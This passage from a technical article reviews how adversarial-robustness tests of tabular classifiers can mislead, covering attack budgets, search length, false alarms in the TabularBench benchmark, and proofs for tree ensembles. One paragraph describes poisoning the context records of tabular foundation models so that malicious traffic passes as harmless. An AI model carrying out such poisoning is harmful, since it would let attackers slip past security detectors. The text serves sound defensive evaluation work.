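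Duplicate records can undermine the second step. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* reports that 722,725 of the 1,772,641 rows in N-BaIoT, a public set of traffic from internet-connected devices, were copies of other rows. If a tester splits such data at random without removing duplicates, many "unseen" starting examples will also be in the training set.

For the third step, Simonetto and colleagues followed published guidelines by allowing the attack four times the distance used in training. A larger distance can reverse the result. *TabularBench* reports a hardened TabNet phishing detector that still caught 91.8% of phishing addresses when the attack could move them by 0.5, but none when it could move them by 5.

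A small budget can also rule out whole types of change. An attack with a budget of 0.5 cannot switch a yes-or-no feature, because that moves a record by 1. This may be why all five malware networks in *TabularBench* looked robust without hardening, catching 93% to 97% of malicious programs under attack. Many of the malware features record whether a program imports a particular function, and the attack probably could not change these features.

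When a tester runs several attacks, an input should count as robust only if all of them fail on it. The worst-case score that Silva and colleagues propose uses the most effective attack for each goal, so it can still overstate robustness. If one attack breaks 30 of 100 inputs and another breaks 20 different ones, counting only the stronger attack's successes leaves 70 inputs that seem robust, when at most 50 are. The same applies to repeated runs of one attack. On the VIME botnet model, accuracy under the attack in *TabularBench* had a standard deviation of almost five percentage points over five runs, so some inputs must have survived one run and not another.

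### When the search stops too early

The length of the search matters as much as the distance. Simonetto and colleagues ran MoEvA2 for different numbers of generations against two unhardened networks:

| Data | Generations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Loans | 50 | 95.45% |
| Loans | 100 | 97.48% |
| Loans | 200 | 98.45% |
| Botnets | 100 | 12.92% |
| Botnets | 500 | 99.48% |
| Botnets | 1,000 | 100% |

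If a tester had chosen 100 generations for the loan data and reused that setting for botnets, they would have concluded that the botnet network resisted 87% of attacks, when it actually resisted none.

The researchers noticed the problem because they looked at the model's scores as well as the success rate. In a trial run of 100 generations, the predicted probability of "botnet" was falling slowly but had not reached the decision threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, a search that lowers a score from 0.95 to 0.60 has a success rate of zero, even though it may be close to succeeding. If the scores are still falling when the search ends, the tester should extend it. This check is less reliable for a forest, because the score can stay flat for many generations and then jump.

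Two of the botnet models in *Constrained Adaptive Attack* also failed under a longer search. After 100 generations, RLN still detected 94.0% of botnet records and VIME 40.8%. Simonetto and colleagues doubled the search to 200 generations, and both rates fell below 40%. At 1,000 generations, both were zero, and only TabTransformer and STG remained robust. More gradient steps had made no difference, so extra computation helped the attack only when it was used for the search.

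Hardening can also slow a search without stopping it. MoEvA2 needed about 100 generations instead of 12 to reach the same success rate against the retrained loan network, so a test of 12 generations would have exaggerated the benefit. Delay was only part of the protection, since Simonetto and colleagues found that the success rate also levelled off at a lower value. Delay offers some protection against an outsider who can submit only a few hundred queries, but little against someone with a good copy of the model, who can search for as long as they like.

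### TabularBench

Hardened models are difficult to compare when studies use different data and attack budgets. *TabularBench* (NeurIPS 2024, Datasets and Benchmarks Track) applies the same procedure to five use cases: botnets, loans, malware, phishing and intensive care. It uses the CAA attack with a distance of 0.5, ten gradient steps and 100 generations of search.

Simonetto and colleagues tested whether synthetic data improves adversarial training. They trained five generative models (WGAN, TableGAN, CTGAN, TVAE and GOGGLE) to imitate each data set and produced 100 synthetic records for every real one, or 1,143,000 for phishing. A sixth method, Cutmix, needs no generative model. It takes two real records of the same class and combines a random half of the features from one with the remaining features from the other. Combining two loans this way will often break the instalment formula.

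Each training batch contained equal numbers of real and synthetic records. In adversarial training, the researchers altered half of each kind, and in the final test they attacked only real records.

Each model is trained with one of six kinds of synthetic data or none, and with or without adversarial training. This makes 14 training methods, the number given in Simonetto's doctoral thesis. The seven that include adversarial training are apparently the benchmark's seven hardening methods. Training five architectures in 14 ways produces 70 models per data set. The detailed results cover 270 models because they leave out the malware data set and have no GOGGLE results for botnets.

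No kind of synthetic data was best for every architecture and dataset. Among the adversarially trained models, those trained with Cutmix had the highest robust accuracy in 7 of the 20 combinations, more than those trained with any of the generative models. Adversarial training on real data alone was best in four combinations: TabNet on phishing, loans and intensive care, and STG on phishing.

The benchmark also confirms that an attack without domain constraints can rank models incorrectly. The standard TabNet botnet model kept its accuracy of 96.1% under such an attack, as good as almost any other model, but its accuracy fell to zero when the attack included the constraints.

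### Robust accuracy and false alarms

*TabularBench* ranks models by robust accuracy on the class an attacker wants to escape. As the retraining experiments showed, a model can score well on this measure by rejecting nearly everything. The benchmark also publishes each model's overall accuracy and recall, which readers can use to calculate how many legitimate cases the model rejects.

| Data and model | Training | Caught, no attack | Caught under CAA | Legitimate cases rejected |
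|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, RLN | Standard | 68.3% | 0.0% | 37% |
| Loans, RLN | Adversarial, TVAE | 67.0% | 64.3% | 38% |
| Loans, STG | Adversarial, CTGAN | 82.0% | 81.2% | 58% |
| Loans, TabNet | Adversarial, GOGGLE | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Phishing, STG | Standard | 93.3% | 58.0% | 9% |
| Phishing, STG | Adversarial | 94.3% | 90.0% | 22% |
| Phishing, TabNet | Standard, WGAN | 99.8% | 95.2% | 77% |
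| Intensive care, RLN | Standard | 77.5% | 60.9% | 20% |
| Intensive care, RLN | Adversarial, TVAE | 77.5% | 71.1% | 25% |
| Botnets, STG | Standard | 95.3% | 95.3% | 0.01% |
| Botnets, STG | Adversarial, TVAE | 98.3% | 98.3% | 57% |

The second row is the most encouraging result in the benchmark. Adversarial training with TVAE data raised the RLN loan model's robust accuracy against CAA with the standard budget from zero to 64.3%, while the share of good loans it rejected hardly changed.

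The STG loan model in the third row has a higher robust accuracy, but it rejects 58% of borrowers who would have repaid. TabNet with GOGGLE data is perfectly robust because it rejects every applicant. Simonetto and colleagues exclude completely collapsed models like this one from their main figures, but nearly collapsed models remain in the ranking. In a 2024 snapshot of the leaderboard, the botnet model in the last row ranked first among the STG models. It caught 12 more of the 407 botnet records in the test set than the model with standard training did, but it raised about 31,000 false alarms instead of 7. The leaderboard lists precision (the share of alarms that are correct) in a separate column, where this model scores 1.3%.

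The detailed figures also show that, after adversarial training, the TabNet model for intensive care predicted death for nearly every patient. It caught 98.4% of deaths, but its overall accuracy was 10.4% on a test set in which 9% of patients died.

Two of the benchmark's conclusions look weaker as a result. One is that CTGAN data is best for performance without an attack. The benchmark measures that performance only on the attacked class, so a model can score higher by raising more alarms. On the loan data, all five architectures had a slightly lower AUROC after standard training with CTGAN data than without it, meaning they separated good loans from bad ones slightly less well.

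Accuracy with an attack and accuracy without one are also correlated after adversarial training. For loans, the correlation rises from 0.15 to 0.76. But a model that rejects everyone scores 100% on both measures and one that accepts everyone scores 0% on both, so a few extreme models can produce a high correlation.

The fixed search length is a further weakness. The benchmark reports a robust accuracy of 94.1% for the standard RLN botnet model, although *Constrained Adaptive Attack* had reduced the robust accuracy of the same type of model to zero with a longer search. Simonetto and colleagues did vary the budget for selected models. On phishing data, the best models trained with both adversarial examples and synthetic data withstood up to 1,000 generations. At a distance of 5, TabNet trained this way still detected more than 40% of phishing addresses, but it detected none when trained with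 adversarial examples alone.

### Later evaluations

Other researchers have so far used little from *TabularBench* beyond its attack and data. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* uses both, but it shares authors with the benchmark. Silva and colleagues class *TabularBench* as a tool built mainly to generate attacks, and complain that specialised frameworks have no standard way to compare the severity of several attacks on one model. The criticism is fair in that the leaderboard uses only CAA. Their own tool runs five attacks but, unlike *TabularBench*, checks only types and categories and leaves dependencies between features to future work.

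*TabAttackBench* (2025) compares attacks instead of defences. It runs five attacks against four models on eleven data sets, and measures how often they succeed and how noticeable their changes are.

The evaluation in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* enforces even fewer rules. It attacks two pretrained models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, as well as XGBoost, on the task of detecting malicious network traffic. The attack can change every feature, limited only by a maximum change per feature and the range of values in the attacked sample. Whole-number features can therefore become fractional, and a flow's average packet size may no longer equal its bytes divided by its packets.

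Leaving out the constraints can bias a test in either direction. In *TabularBench*, invalid results count as failed attacks, so an attack that ignores the constraints makes a model look safer than it is. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, every changed prediction counts as a success, valid or not, so the results probably overstate what an attacker on a real network could do. The researchers describe their results as evidence about the models, not about traffic that anyone could send.

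Their comparison with random noise is worth copying, however. On N-BaIoT, with changes of up to half a standard deviation per feature, the attack changed 64.7% of XGBoost's correct predictions and random noise of the same size changed 26.1%. On CIC-IDS2017, the attack beat noise against TabICL by 35 percentage points with the smallest changes allowed but by less than one point with the largest, because almost any change that large was enough to change the model's prediction. If a retest shows the same pattern, the model is fragile in general, and its developer may need to fix that before addressing deliberate attacks.

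Someone may also be able to tamper with the labelled records that TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL use as context, which attacks on single records don't test. To test this, the researchers altered 10 of 2,000 context records, giving each an unusual pattern of values and the label "harmless". On CIC-IDS2017, malicious traffic with the same pattern then passed as harmless 95.9% of the time with TabPFN-2.5 and 99.7% with TabICL, while accuracy on ordinary traffic barely changed. Anyone who hardens such a model by putting adversarial examples in its context therefore has to protect that context.

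### What a proof can add

However thorough the retest, it can only find weaknesses. If every attack fails on an input, a better attack might still succeed. To certify a decision is to prove that no altered record within a given distance would change it. The share of inputs with a correct and certified decision gives a lower limit on robustness, while attacks give an upper one:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

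If a developer can certify 40% of inputs and the best attack leaves 64% correctly classified, the true figure lies somewhere between.

Tree models suit this kind of proof because they divide the possible inputs into a finite number of boxes. The exact solver of Kantchelian and colleagues can supply such a proof, but it may run for a very long time. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives a faster method. Each leaf of a tree corresponds to a box of inputs, and if every two boxes in a set overlap, all of them share at least one point. One can therefore find the worst outcome for a whole forest by picking one leaf per tree so that every pair of boxes overlaps and the leaf values add up to the worst total.

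Finding the best such set is still slow for a large forest. The method can instead solve the problem for small groups of trees and add up the groups' worst totals. One input may not be able to produce all those totals at once, so the sum can overstate the danger but never understate it. On ten data sets, Chen and colleagues report that this was hundreds of times faster than an exact solver, with limits close to the true values. It handled boosted models with hundreds of deep trees.

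Another option is to train a model that is easy to check. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) requires a minimum distance between the cut-offs that different trees use for the same feature. Suppose an attack can move income up or down by at most 100. If the income cut-offs in different trees are more than 200 apart, the attack can cross income cut-offs in at most one tree. The program can then analyse each tree separately and combine the results, in time that grows only slightly faster than the size of the model. The distance requirement restricts which trees the training method may build.

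### Certificates with domain constraints

These methods normally consider every record within the distance, including those that violate domain constraints. Their certificates still hold for valid records, which are a subset of these, and do not depend on a complete list of constraints. But a model may fail the check because of records that cannot exist.

For example, a model might add the values of three trees and reject an applicant if the total is above zero. An applicant asks for 10,000 over 36 months at 1% interest a month, and only the amount and the instalment can change. The first tree gives −0.1 if the loan is above 9,900 and 0.4 otherwise. The second gives −0.4 if the instalment is at most 325 and 0.2 otherwise. The third gives 0.2 whatever the applicant changes.

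| Loan | Instalment | Total | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 9,900 | At most 325 | −0.3 | No |
| Above 9,900 | Above 325 | 0.3 | Yes |
| At most 9,900 | At most 325 | 0.2 | Yes |
| At most 9,900 | Above 325 | 0.8 | Yes |

Without the instalment formula, the decision can't be certified because of the first row. Under the formula, a loan above 9,900 has an instalment above 328.82, so the first row is impossible. Every remaining total leads to rejection, so the decision is certified.

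*Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020) offers a way to include such rules. It reduces many questions about tree models to finding the best or worst output among inputs that satisfy given conditions. The search improves its answer step by step, so a tester can stop it early and still have a usable limit. Linear rules are the easiest to include. For a formula like the instalment, the tester can substitute a looser rule that allows every valid record and some invalid ones, and the certificate remains sound.

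In a proof, an overly strict rule is far more dangerous than a missing one. If the constraints require all students to be under 36, the proof does not cover a 40-year-old student, and the certificate may be false for that customer. A missing rule only makes a certificate harder to obtain. Testers who want a proof should therefore include only rules they are sure of and leave out those that an algorithm has mined from data.

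A certificate also covers only the distance it was computed for, and does not show whether the original decision was right. Certification could still help test the retrained loan forest. MoEvA2 succeeded against it on only 3.90% of loans, but this search is known to miss many adversarial examples for forests. Before retraining, the forest had 125 trees, well within the size that Chen and colleagues could handle. Running their method on the same 4,000 loans would show how many of the roughly 96% that withstood MoEvA2 are guaranteed to withstand any attack within a given distance.
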